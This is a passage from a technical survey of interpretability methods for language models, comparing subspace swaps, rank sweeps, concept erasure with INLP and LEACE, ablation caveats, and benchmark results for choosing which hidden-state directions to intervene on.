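Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared random subspaces with high-variance ones in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They studied Qwen3-8B, which writes out long reasoning before it answers or skips it, depending on a few tokens in the prompt. They trained the model by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with reasoning switched off. Its accuracy on 90 competition problems, also with reasoning off, rose from 18.9% to 41.1%, and they asked whether the training had partly switched reasoning back on.

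They estimated an eight-dimensional subspace at each layer from the original model alone. For 128 training prompts, they passed the same response through the model with the reasoning mode on and off and took the difference between the hidden states at each token. The mean difference gave one direction. For the other seven, they dropped the first four tokens, scaled each difference to length 1, and took the directions of largest remaining variation. Without the first two steps, a single outlier token would have determined the leading direction.

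One version of the model then generated a response while the other processed the same tokens. The researchers replaced the generating model's component in the subspace with the other model's at every token, after each of the first 35 of 36 layers. The table shows how much of the accuracy gain this removed from the trained model or transferred to the original one.

| Subspace at each layer | Gain removed | Gain transferred |
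|---|---|---|
| Reasoning subspace, 8 dimensions | 75% | 50% |
| Reasoning subspace, 16 dimensions | not tested | 60% |
| Mean difference alone | 22% | not tested |
| Principal components, 8 dimensions | 22% | 25% |
| Random, 8 dimensions | −3% | 10% |

Each condition has 180 responses, and the full gain is 40 more correct answers. Doubling the rank from 8 to 16 added only four correct answers, the same number that the random subspace transferred, so there is little evidence that the extra dimensions matter. The reasoning subspace removed 30 correct answers and the principal components removed 9, which is a much clearer difference. Zhu and colleagues fixed the rank, the layers and this comparison before they saw any results on the competition problems.

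The principal components are an imperfect negative control. Depending on the layer, 8% to 22% of the reasoning subspace lies within their span, compared with about 0.2% for a random subspace. Some of their effect could come from this overlap. The size of the edit also depends on how far the two versions of the model differ along the swapped directions, and this distance is not the same for the principal components and the reasoning subspace.

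The 0.2% figure for random subspaces also doesn't apply directly here, because the researchers swapped eight dimensions at each of 35 layers. If the effects add up across layers, random subspaces could transfer about 7%. They actually transferred 10%, which is well within the noise.

### Another task's subspace, and the complement

In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how Llama-3-8B infers a task from examples in its prompt. They used 34 relations, such as country to capital, with twelve examples per prompt. At the last token of layer 30, they computed the covariance between the hidden states and the unembedding vectors of the correct answers' first tokens. They kept the leading singular vectors that accounted for 98% of the squared covariance. These vectors span 73 of the hidden state's 4,096 dimensions.

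The examples in the source prompts followed a consistent relation, and those in the base prompts did not. Accuracy was 66.0% on the source prompts and 40.0% on the base prompts. Swapping the 73 dimensions raised base accuracy to 60.5%, which closed 78.8% of the gap. Swapping the full state raised it to 65.5%, while swapping the other 4,023 dimensions left it at 40.0%.

They then swapped between prompts that asked about the same entity but used different relations. A swap succeeded if the model gave the answer for the source's relation:

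- no swap: 2.5%
- fitted subspace: 58.8%
- random subspace of the same rank: 2.3%
- subspace of the same rank from an unrelated task: 3.3%

The control from another task is better than the random one because it comes from the same fitting procedure. Neither control tests whether the fitted subspace carries the relation or just the answer. A subspace that carries just the answer could also succeed, because layer 30 is near the end of a 32-layer model, the researchers built the subspace from the answers' unembedding vectors, and a swap succeeds when the model gives the source's answer. If each relation shifted the hidden state by a constant vector, 34 relations would need at most 33 dimensions. The larger rank suggests that the subspace also holds information about individual answers, or noise.

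If the output is a linear function of the hidden state, the effects of swapping a subspace and swapping its complement add up to the effect of the full swap. Accuracy needn't add up this way, because it changes only when a swap flips an answer. If each swap succeeds alone, the hidden state may hold redundant copies of the variable. If neither succeeds alone but the full swap does, later layers may need information from both parts.

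The complement can also carry useful information, despite the 0% result. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues took the change that the examples cause in the hidden state and added part of it to the state for a prompt without examples. When they added the part in the complement, accuracy rose from 39% to 58% as the number of examples grew. When they added the part in the fitted subspace, accuracy reached about 66%, compared with 75% for the model with all its examples. The fitted subspace is still far more effective for its size.

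The estimated rank stayed between 61 and 74 across different numbers of training prompts and examples. The 98% threshold applies to covariance, not to the effect of a swap, so a rank below 73 might also work.

### The full state is not a ceiling

A language model asked "What is not the capital of Spain?" may still answer "Madrid". Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied this failure in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, partly using rank-4 subspaces trained with DAS at the last token of the prompt, just before an MLP. For individual answers, they trained one subspace per category, such as cities, so that a swap would make the source prompt's answer more probable ("Paris" instead of "Madrid"). For the category itself, they trained another subspace so that a swap would make sample answers from the source prompt's category more probable, whatever that prompt's own answer was.

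These swaps were trained and tested only on questions without a negation. The subspaces were then kept fixed to measure how adding "not" moves the hidden state within them. The swaps therefore don't show that negation works through four dimensions.

The table gives the results for the category subspaces. A shift of 0% means the swap left the relative probability of the two categories unchanged, and 100% means the swap moved it to its value under the source prompt.

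| Model | Trained, rank 4 | Random, rank 4 | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3-4B | 80.1% | 0.2% | 70.3% |
| Gemma 3-12B | 74.3% | −1.7% | 108.8% |
| Llama 3.1-8B | 141.6% | 0.4% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 103.5% | 0.0% | 67.9% |

In three of the four models, swapping four trained dimensions had more effect than swapping the full hidden state. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval of 58% to 280% for Llama, but Yoon and colleagues are right to treat the full swap as a comparison and not an upper bound. The trained direction for name position in GPT-2 small also had more effect than the full swap. Swapping the category subspace shifted the model's preference between answers within a category by only 1.0% to 4.6%, whereas a subspace that merely copied answers should have changed which answer the model preferred.

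Swapping the subspaces for individual answers shifted the preference by 9% to 45%, depending on the model and category. For people's names in Qwen3.5-9B, the shift was 13.9%, compared with 100% for the full state, perhaps because four dimensions are too few to distinguish hundreds of names. For sports in Llama, swapping the trained subspace again had more effect than swapping the full state (13.2% against 9.2%).

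### Sweeping the rank

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, argue that trained swaps can put a bound on how many dimensions an effect needs, while steering and erasure cannot. The variable they study is whether an answer to a TruthfulQA question is correct. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, steering along a probe direction lowered the error rate from 61% to 52%. This shows that one direction has an effect, but other directions might have one too.

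Erasure methods, which remove a variable from the hidden state, don't measure how many dimensions the model uses for a two-valued variable. In theory, removing a single direction is enough to hide such a variable from every linear probe, whether the model uses one dimension or eight.

Cho and colleagues trained DAS subspaces so that swapping them between correct and incorrect answers would flip the predicted correctness. They tried nine sizes from 1 to 32 dimensions at one layer of each of five models and found the best score at five dimensions or fewer.

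| Model | Best rank | AUROC at best rank | AUROC at rank 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5 | 0.762 | 0.735 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 0.944 | 0.935 |
| Mistral-7B | 3 | 0.927 | 0.906 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3 | 0.916 | 0.894 |

The argument about steering and erasure is sound, but the upper limit on the number of dimensions needed comes from varying the rank of the swap, whether or not the subspace is trained. A successful swap of five principal components would also show that five dimensions suffice, though training can lower that limit by finding a smaller subspace that works.

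The scores are also weak evidence for a causal limit. AUROC measures how well the method separates correct from incorrect answers, not how often a swap changes the output. The best score exceeds the one at rank 32 by only 0.009 to 0.034. The score probably declines because more directions are harder to fit with limited data. A larger subspace need not score worse, since it could always include the smaller one and add directions along which the inputs barely differ. When Cho and colleagues chose directions by partial least squares and made no swaps, GPT-2's score also fell, from 0.758 at rank 3 to 0.621 at rank 32.

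In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) chose the rank based on what the network did after the edit. They trained a recurrent network with a hidden state of 192 numbers to predict how two objects move and collide. For each of 1,024 examples, they took the difference between the hidden states with and without a change to one velocity component. They then computed the singular vectors of these differences to find directions.

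A linear map then predicted how far to move along each direction, given the objects' state and the requested change. They edited the hidden state once and let the network predict the next 12 steps by itself. Ranks 1 and 2 failed, but rank 4, the next one they had planned to test, passed. They kept rank 4 for three newly trained networks, and two passed all the main tests.

The researchers could change four quantities: two velocity components for each of two objects. If the hidden state responds linearly to each quantity, four directions are enough to capture the changes, whatever else the network represents. The result may therefore depend as much on which edits the researchers made as on the network.

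Liu and Chen also repeated the test with changes to an object's position. All three networks passed the basic test of the predicted motion with the intended edit, but they also passed with a random edit of the same length and with no edit. Without these controls, the intended edit would have looked successful.

### What a sufficient rank proves

If a swap of rank k works, then k dimensions are enough to change this output on these pairs at this site, but the model doesn't necessarily use k dimensions. Liu and Chen make this distinction for their own result. In a linear approximation of the network's next step, only 1.6% to 2.8% of the influence of their four dimensions stayed within them, and the rest spread to the other 188. Changing the four dimensions can therefore alter the computation, but they aren't a self-contained part of it. The number of dimensions that Boundless DAS learns also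 doesn't establish how many the model uses.

**Swapping one dimension can be enough.** If the measured output is linear in the hidden state, a swap along its readout direction has the full effect on that output for every pair of inputs, even if the variable is spread over a hundred dimensions. For m such outputs, swapping the span of their m readout directions is enough. A low sufficient rank may therefore mean only that the researcher measured a low-dimensional output.

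**A network can keep redundant copies of a variable.** Suppose that two coordinates each hold the same variable, 0 or 1, and the network outputs "yes" if their sum exceeds 0.5. With (0, 0) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, swapping only the first coordinate gives (1, 0) and changes the answer to "yes". A researcher might conclude that the network uses only that coordinate. But if the base and source are exchanged, the same swap gives (0, 1), and the answer stays "yes". A swap along (1, 1), scaled to length 1, changes the answer in both cases, and it also has rank 1, although the network reads two coordinates.

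**One variable can need several dimensions.** Suppose a network places the twelve months around a circle, with January at (1, 0), April at (0, 1) and July at (−1, 0). Replacing January's first coordinate with July's gives July exactly, so rank 1 would appear sufficient in an experiment with only these two months. But replacing January's first coordinate with April's gives (0, 0), the centre of the circle, which is not a month. Swapping between all twelve months requires two dimensions, even though the month is a single variable. A curve that bends through more dimensions would need a higher rank.

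## Ablating a subspace and what the loss of performance shows

Ablation tests whether a model needs a subspace to produce its usual output. For example, if a language model predicts words less well after a researcher deletes part-of-speech information from its hidden states, the model presumably used that information. This inference is weaker if the deletion leaves some of the part-of-speech information behind or removes other information too.

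### Iterative nullspace projection

A newly trained probe can often still predict a variable after a projection, as it could with the language subspaces. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) addressed this with iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the variable from the hidden states.
2. Subtract from each state the part that lies in the span of the classifier's weight vectors, so that this classifier gives every input the same scores.
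3. Train a new classifier on the edited states and subtract the span of its weights too.
4. Stop when a new classifier does no better than always guessing the most common class.

GloVe word embeddings assign one fixed vector to each word. After 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender from these vectors, a linear classifier's accuracy at telling male-associated from female-associated words had fallen from 100% to 49.3%. A small neural network still reached 85.0%, so the vectors retained gender information that a linear classifier could not use.

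INLP can delete as many dimensions per round as there are classes. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) instead projects out the difference between the class means, which makes the means coincide. One projection was enough to hide gender, while INLP needed 10 to 15. INLP's extra rounds brought the embeddings closer to human ratings of word similarity, but random projections after the mean projection had the same effect. The later rounds therefore seem to delete directions that have little to do with gender.

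### LEACE

Least-squares concept erasure, which *LEACE* (2023) introduced, hides a variable from linear models with the smallest possible mean squared change to the hidden states. It relies on a proof that three conditions are equivalent:

- Every class has the same mean hidden state.
- Every coordinate of the hidden state has zero covariance with every class label.
- No linear classifier achieves a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss such as cross-entropy.

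If the loss is convex, a classifier's average loss over the states of a class is at least its loss at the class mean. If all the class means coincide, the classifier gives them all the same scores, so its average loss can be no lower than that of a constant guess.

Accuracy is not a convex loss, so a linear classifier can sometimes still beat chance. Suppose the states of one class lie at −1, −1 and 2 on a line, and those of the other lie at 1, 1 and −2. Both means are 0, but a threshold at 0 classifies four of the six states correctly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes a similar point about AUROC.

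Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the hidden states and C the matrix of covariances between the hidden state and the labels, with one column per class. A linear edit that turns h into Ph + b meets the conditions exactly when PC = 0. Many edits do, and the one with the smallest change is

r(h) = h − W⁻¹ΠW(h − μ).

Here μ is the mean state, W = Σ^(−1/2) is the whitening matrix, which makes all directions uncorrelated with variance 1, and Π is the orthogonal projection onto the span of WC. The formula whitens the state, takes the part that covaries with the labels, undoes the whitening and subtracts the result. If the states do not vary along some directions, pseudoinverses replace the inverses.

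For two classes with mean difference Δ, this simplifies to

r(h) = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·Δ)] Δ, with w = Σ⁻¹Δ.

The vector w is the direction of the least-squares probe, so LEACE measures the variable along the filter and removes it along the pattern. An ordinary projection uses the same direction for both.

A four-point dataset from *LEACE* shows that a perfect probe can point in a different direction from the difference between the class means. The points (1, 2) and (−1, 0) have the label +1, and (1, 0) and (−1, −2) have the label −1. The label is always the second coordinate minus the first, so a probe along (−1, 1) classifies every point correctly. The class means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so their difference points along (0, 1).

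| Method | Measures along | Moves the state along | Best linear accuracy afterwards | Mean squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projecting out the probe direction | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1) | 75% | 0.5 |
| Projecting out the mean difference | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 50% | 2 |
| LEACE | (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | 50% | 1 |

Projecting out the probe direction puts all four points on the line through the origin and (1, 1). The points labelled +1 land at (1.5, 1.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), and the others at (0.5, 0.5) and (−1.5, −1.5), so a single threshold still classifies three of them correctly. INLP would then train a second probe and project out (1, 1) as well, which would erase the whole hidden state even though the first coordinate is unrelated to the label. LEACE keeps the first coordinate and copies it into the second.

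*MidSteer* (2026) proves that projecting out the mean difference is the same as LEACE when the hidden states have mean zero and their coordinates are uncorrelated with variance 1.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested which properties a model uses by removing them. They used INLP to remove a linguistic property from BERT's final hidden states, which have 768 dimensions, then passed the edited states to the word-prediction layer and measured accuracy. Because any edit might lower accuracy, they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the experiment below, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy without an edit was 94%.

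| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy after INLP | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Fine part of speech | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named-entity type | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

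Removing either kind of part-of-speech information did far more damage than removing random directions. Removing phrase-boundary information did no damage, although probes could detect it well, so BERT apparently does not depend on it in its last layer. The result for syntactic dependencies is hard to interpret because accuracy was very low in both conditions. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns of such floor effects, which can hide differences between an ablation and its control.

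As a second control, Elazar and colleagues attached a learned code for the true value of the property to each edited state and retrained the output layer. If the edit had removed only the property, this should have restored the model's accuracy. Accuracy recovered to 97% for coarse part of speech but reached only 74% for dependencies, so INLP must have removed other useful information too.

### Probes that remove correlated features

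The control with random directions does not detect one important kind of error. Suppose a classifier decides by the sign of the first coordinate and ignores the second, which represents a concept. The states with the concept are (1, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 3), and those without it are (−1, −1), (−1, −2) and (1, −3).

The second coordinate alone separates the two groups. However, INLP often uses support vector machines as probes, which find the direction with the widest gap between the groups, here (1, 1). Projecting out this direction turns (1, 2) into (−0.5, 0.5), which reverses the classifier's answer even though the classifier never used the concept.

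Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that such mixing occurs whenever the task's own features also separate the examples closest to the ideal probe's boundary. They tested the consequences on classifiers that could not depend on the concept, because it had the same value in every training example. For one classifier, which judged whether one sentence contradicted another, the concept was the presence of a negation word such as "never".

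Removing this concept eventually reduced accuracy to chance whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data used for INLP, although the removal should have had no effect. Accuracy fell below 60% on two Twitter datasets. A researcher who relied on these drops would wrongly conclude that the classifiers used the concepts.

A random edit does not target the task's features, so it cannot reveal this problem. Supplying the true labels is only a partial check. If the concept matches the task label in 80% of examples, a retrained output layer could reach 80% accuracy from the concept alone, whether or not the original model used it.

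In the six-point example, neither projecting out the mean difference nor LEACE changes any of the classifier's answers. But both methods remove every coordinate's covariance with the concept, so they can still alter a coordinate that correlates with the concept but serves another purpose in the model.

### Repeating the test with smaller edits

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments. INLP removed 240 to 779 directions, while the other methods removed one per class, for a total of 12 to 45. The table gives BERT's word accuracy after each edit and after removing the same number of random directions.

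| Property | INLP | Random | Mean projection | Random | LEACE | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syntactic dependency | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

For two of the three properties, removing random directions did more damage than removing the directions INLP found. This contradicts the original result for fine part of speech. The new run needed 765 INLP directions instead of 585, so the random control left almost none of BERT's 768 dimensions.

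The control may also have been unfair to INLP because INLP's directions overlap. In the masked-word version of the experiment, removing 900 INLP directions reduced the rank of the hidden states by only 440, whereas 900 random directions would span the whole space.

The results for mean projection and LEACE are much better evidence that the word-prediction layer uses these properties. Both edits lowered accuracy more than their controls did in all three cases, and supplying the true labels restored it to about 97%. But the size of the drop is not a good measure of how much BERT relies on a property. For dependencies, mean projection lowered accuracy by 14.6 points and LEACE by 7.3, even though a new probe scored 14.3% after either edit.

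Part of the advantage over the random controls could also come from larger edits. With masked words, the states had an average cosine similarity of 0.81 to the originals after mean projection for dependencies, compared with 0.97 after the random control. For an orthogonal projection, these similarities mean removing roughly 34% and 6% of a state's squared length.

The ablation method can also change where a model appears to use a property. When *LEACE* removed part of speech from one layer of BERT at a time, the effect was small up to layer 8 and largest at layer 11. With INLP, the effect was largest at layer 6. INLP had reduced the rank by 360, compared with 17 for LEACE, so much of its effect at layer 6 may have been general damage. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11, but they subtracted the effect of their random control.

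### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) proposes checking the edited hidden states before drawing conclusions from the model's output. Completeness measures how fully an edit changed the target variable, and selectivity measures how little it changed other variables. The paper's reliability score is the harmonic mean of the two.

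They measure both with validation probes, trained on separate data in which the variables are independent. For a two-valued variable, let p be the probability that the probe gives to one of the values after an ablation. Then

completeness = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|,

which is 1 when the probe is undecided. If the edit is meant to set a new value instead, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to this value. Selectivity compares a probe's predictions for another variable before and after the edit, and is 1 if they stay the same.

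They tested six methods on BERT with sentences such as "the boy with the keys [MASK] the door". The target variable was the number of the subject ("boy"), and the other variable was the number of the nearer noun ("keys"). At the last layer, at each method's most reliable setting, three of them scored as follows:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
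| INLP | Removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |
| AlterRep | Setting the opposite value | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP but pushes the hidden state to the other side of their boundaries. Canby and colleagues suggest that its advantage comes from the kind of state it creates. Replacing "boy" with "boys" gives a natural sentence with the opposite number, but no English sentence has a subject whose number is missing. The validation probes were never trained on hidden states with number removed, so their predictions for those states may be unreliable.

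The completeness scores for removal are therefore weaker evidence than they seem. A score of 0.33 means the probe gave one of the two values a probability of 0.83 on average. The score does not depend on whether that value was correct, so a probe that was equally confident but wrong half the time would get the same score. The results show that the probes still favored one value after INLP, but not that the subject's number remained readable. The researchers did not test mean projection or LEACE.

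### When performance falls

A drop in performance shows that the model used the variable only if three premises hold:

- The edit removed nothing else that the model needed.
- Later layers process the edited state as they would process a natural one.
- A control edit of similar size and rank did less damage.

An experiment in *LEACE* shows how much the first premise matters. The experiment erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models, starting with the first layer and fitting each eraser to states already changed by the earlier erasures. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces of the same rank left it at 0.69. An orthogonal projection that also hid part of speech from linear models raised the loss to 3.24. Both edits removed the same linear information, so the difference in loss must come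 from what else they changed.

In Pythia-6.9B, erasing part-of-speech information with LEACE raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57. A model that predicts tokens only from their overall frequency would have a loss of 2.66. Losing part-of-speech information should not make a model worse than one that ignores context, so some of the increase probably comes from unnatural hidden states. LEACE can also lengthen hidden states, because its projection is not orthogonal. In early experiments, this made some models' outputs diverge, and the researchers had to blend LEACE with an orthogonal projection.

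Even setting a component to zero can strongly push the hidden state in one direction. Suppose two classes lie at 4 and 6 along a direction. Setting the component to 5 favours neither class, but setting it to 0 puts the state five times as far from the midpoint as either class normally is. Later layers may treat the result as an extreme example of the lower class. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) measures ablations on a scale of this kind. Zero ablation and mean ablation give different doses on that scale, and some of these doses are outside the natural range.

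### When performance does not fall

The opposite conclusion, that the model does not use the variable, needs its own premises:

- The edit removed the variable in every form that later layers can read.
- No other layer, token position or direction supplies a copy.
- Later layers do not compensate for the loss.
- The task requires the variable, and the measure of performance is sensitive enough to show the loss.

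Linear erasure alone does not satisfy the first premise, since a neural network still recovered gender from the GloVe embeddings. A variable hidden across a whole dataset can also remain decodable within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues point out that gender could be undecodable across all professions but decodable among nurses.

*What does the Particle Transformer know about QCD?* (2026) reduces this problem for numerical variables. It divides each variable's values into 20 ranges and erases the labels for all 20, which also removes peaks and other non-monotonic patterns. It counts an erasure as complete only if new linear probes perform close to chance on held-out data.

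Information erased at one point in a network may become decodable again later. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) used LEACE to remove a measure of how extended an object is. A newly trained probe then explained none of the measure's variance, compared with 90% before. After the next attention step, the measure was almost as decodable as it was without the erasure. According to the paper, this does not show whether the model recomputed the same representation or formed a different one.

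Elazar and colleagues found similar recovery in BERT. When they removed coarse part-of-speech information from one of the first seven layers, the accuracy of probes on later layers fell by only 6 to 13 percentage points. When they removed it from the upper layers, accuracy fell by 17 to 46 points. These results are for unmasked words. When words were masked, information removed from the lower layers was harder to recover.

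Later components can also compensate for an ablation without restoring the variable. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that ablating one attention layer of a language model made another layer contribute more to the answer. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found imperfect and noisy compensation for individual attention heads in several models. These experiments ablated whole layers or heads, and ablating a subspace may have a different effect.

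Compensation also makes "necessary" ambiguous. The model may not need the ablated part if later layers are free to respond, but the same ablation may lower performance if the researcher holds the other components at their usual values. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that a claim of necessity therefore has to specify what stays fixed.

### Ablating and swapping the same subspace

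For a linear output and two equally common classes, mean ablation along a unit vector u changes the output by (r·u)(u·Δ)/2 on average, up to sign. This is half the average effect of a swap between the classes, so the two interventions measure the same thing. Ablation therefore does not protect against a direction that combines a disconnected part with a dormant one.

The main advantage of a swap is that we can predict which answer it should produce. In the verb task, we would expect damage to the hidden state to leave about half the answers correct. AlterRep, which resembles a swap more than an ablation, reduced accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero at most settings. BERT was therefore giving the opposite verb form almost every time, which damage alone would not explain. However, the edit came just before the word-prediction layer, so it may have changed the grammatical number of the verb BERT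 was about to produce rather than that of the subject.

*Causal Abstraction* (2023) says that ablation studies are meant to determine whether a model uses a concept, but do not characterise how the model uses it. Swaps can test hypotheses about how, as they did in the price-range task.

A swap can also detect a subspace that affects the model's output even though ablating it does not reduce performance. Consider the earlier network with two redundant coordinates, which answers "yes" if their sum exceeds 0.5. Setting the first coordinate to its mean of 0.5 turns (0, 0) into (0.5, 0) and (1, 1) into (0.5, 1), and neither answer changes. Swapping a 1 into the first coordinate of (0, 0) did change the answer. The ablation shows that the network can do without that coordinate's exact value, but only the swap shows that the coordinate affects the output.

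## The selection methods compared on shared tasks

Researchers usually test a new way of choosing a subspace on their own task, against one or two alternatives. Benchmarks fix the models, prompts and scoring, which makes results easier to compare. Benchmarks also cover methods that break the hidden state into many parts and then choose which to swap.

### Feature masks and sparse autoencoders

A feature mask keeps the basis fixed and learns only which coordinates to swap. If c_i is the hidden state's i-th coordinate in the chosen basis, the swap sets

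c_i′ = c_i,base + m_i(c_i,source − c_i,base),

where m_i is 1 for the coordinates it copies and 0 for the rest. Training uses weights between 0 and 1 and adjusts them until swaps produce the predicted outputs. A mask therefore needs the same prompt pairs as distributed alignment search (DAS), but it has only one trained number per coordinate. The basis can be the neurons themselves, the principal components or a learned dictionary. A mask on neurons cannot isolate a variable that lies along a slanted direction, such as the first input of the rotated AND network.

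The usual learned dictionary is a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Its encoder computes an activation f_j(h) for each of thousands of features, most of which are zero on any given input. Its decoder rebuilds the state by adding up the features' directions d_j, each multiplied by its activation. Swapping a chosen set of features gives

h′ = h_base + Σ_j (f_j(h_source) − f_j(h_base)) d_j.

This swap keeps the part of the base state that the SAE fails to reconstruct. The encoder, rather than a projection, determines how far the state moves along each direction. If a feature is inactive on both prompts, swapping it does nothing, even when the two states differ along its direction d_j.

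### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, describe a hidden state by the region it lies in and its position within that region. Their mixture of factor analysers (MFA) models the states as many Gaussian clouds. Cloud k has a centre μ_k and a matrix W_k, whose columns span the main directions of variation inside the cloud. Each state h has a probability R_k(h) of belonging to cloud k and coordinates z_k(h) within it, so that

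h ≈ Σ_k R_k(h) [μ_k + W_k z_k(h)].

Fitting the clouds requires no labels. The largest versions have 32,000 clouds with ten directions each, fitted to 100 million hidden states. For Llama-3.1-8B, the centres and directions alone come to about 1.4 billion numbers.

A researcher can swap the region probabilities, the coordinates within regions, or both, and a feature mask selects which. The probabilities depend non-linearly on h, so this is not a linear subspace swap. The objection to unrestricted non-linear maps applies less here, because the clouds are fitted only to hidden states and the model's outputs are used only to train the mask.

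### The benchmark's tasks and scoring

Mueller and colleagues compared swaps on five tasks:

- Simple questions about the colours of objects, with four options. The variables are the position of the right option and the letter that labels it.
- School science questions from the ARC dataset, with the same two variables.
- Two-digit addition, where the variable is the carried 1.
- The name task in GPT-2 small, where the variables are the position and identity of the repeated name.
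- RAVEL, a set of questions about cities, where the variables are a city's country, continent and language.

The comparison used only prompts that the model answered correctly. At each layer, the researchers tried a few token positions and kept the best one. They then reported the average score over layers and the score at the best layer. The score is interchange intervention accuracy, except in the name task, where it is the squared error of a predicted logit difference.

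The prompt pairs make the tasks demanding because swapping the correct option's position should produce a different answer from swapping its letter. Suppose the base prompt labels its options X, C, P and A, and the second is correct, while the source prompt labels its options K, B, Q and D, and the fourth is correct. Swapping in the source's position should produce "A", and swapping in the source's letter should produce "D". A subspace that carries both variables cannot pass both tests.

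The table gives the average score over layers for some of the variables, with the best layer in brackets. The figures for random subspaces come from *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026), and the rest come from Mueller and colleagues. The letter and position columns are for the colour questions.

| Swapped part | Continent, Gemma-2 | Country, Gemma-2 | Letter, Gemma-2 | Position, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
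|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS subspace | 75 (85) | 57 (67) | 95 (97) | 77 (93) | 54 (65) |
| Masked neurons | 66 (71) | 53 (65) | 84 (99) | 63 (84) | 47 (58) |
| Masked SAE features | 64 (72) | 49 (56) | 73 (90) | 51 (65) | 38 (55) |
| Masked principal components | 63 (70) | 47 (53) | 57 (96) | 52 (81) | 37 (56) |
| Full vector | 48 (62) | 49 (57) | 61 (100) | 44 (77) | 35 (45) |
| Random subspace | – | – | 19 (28) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) |

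DAS had the best average in 19 of the benchmark's 20 combinations of model and variable. SAE features did worse on average than plain neurons in all 16 combinations that included both. Reconstruction error may be part of the reason, because selecting every SAE feature still leaves the base's reconstruction error in place, while selecting every neuron reproduces the full swap. For the answer letter in Gemma-2, copying the full vector scored 100 at the best layer and SAE features scored 90.

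Principal components did especially badly on the colour questions. Mueller and colleagues suspect that the small training set of about 100 examples was the cause, since n hidden states can give at most n − 1 components.

### Why copying everything can score 100 or fail

In the last layers, the hidden state at the final token mainly determines the next token. Copying all of it makes the model give the source's answer, which is the right outcome when the variable is the answer letter. Copying the full vector therefore scores 100 on this variable at its best layer. DAS scores slightly lower on this variable, perhaps because its subspace has a fixed number of dimensions.

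When the target is the position, the same swap usually produces the wrong letter. The full vector averages only 44 over all layers. Its best score, 77, comes from a layer where the final token already carries the position but not much of the letter.

RAVEL is even harder for the full vector. In half of the pairs, the question is about the attribute the swap should change, and in the other half it is about a different attribute, so the answer must stay the same. For example, swapping a city's continent should not change the answer to a question about its language. Copying the whole state at the city's name replaces every attribute, so it fails on the second half.

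A swap that changes nothing would score about 50 on RAVEL, because the answer should stay the same in half of the pairs. The averages for country in Gemma-2, from 47 to 57, are close to that baseline. The continent results separate the methods much better.

For answer position, there are three kinds of pairs: those that differ in position, in letters, or in both. The base's own answer is correct only when the letters alone differ, which explains why random subspaces score 33.

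*PLOT* (2026) instead tests each swap on two separate sets of pairs, one in which the variable changes and one in which it stays the same. A method that finds nothing would score badly on the first set and well on the second. The benchmark reports an average over both kinds of pair, as *PLOT* also does by default, but a subspace that transfers the variable with side effects can get the same average as one that hardly transfers it at all.

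### The carried 1

No method recovered the carry reliably. Half of the source prompts in this task are random, and about half of those have the same carry as the base prompt. The rest of the source prompts always have a different carry, so a swap that changes nothing would score about 25, close to the 26 for random subspaces. In Gemma-2, every method averaged between 29 and 33. Scores were higher in Llama-3.1, but even DAS reached only 65 at its best layer.

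Mueller and colleagues suggest several explanations. Llama's tokenizer encodes a two-digit number as a single token, while Gemma's encodes each digit separately, which could explain the difference between the models. The models may also add without computing a carry, or they may store the carry in a form that linear methods cannot isolate. The scores alone are not enough to tell which of these explanations is correct.

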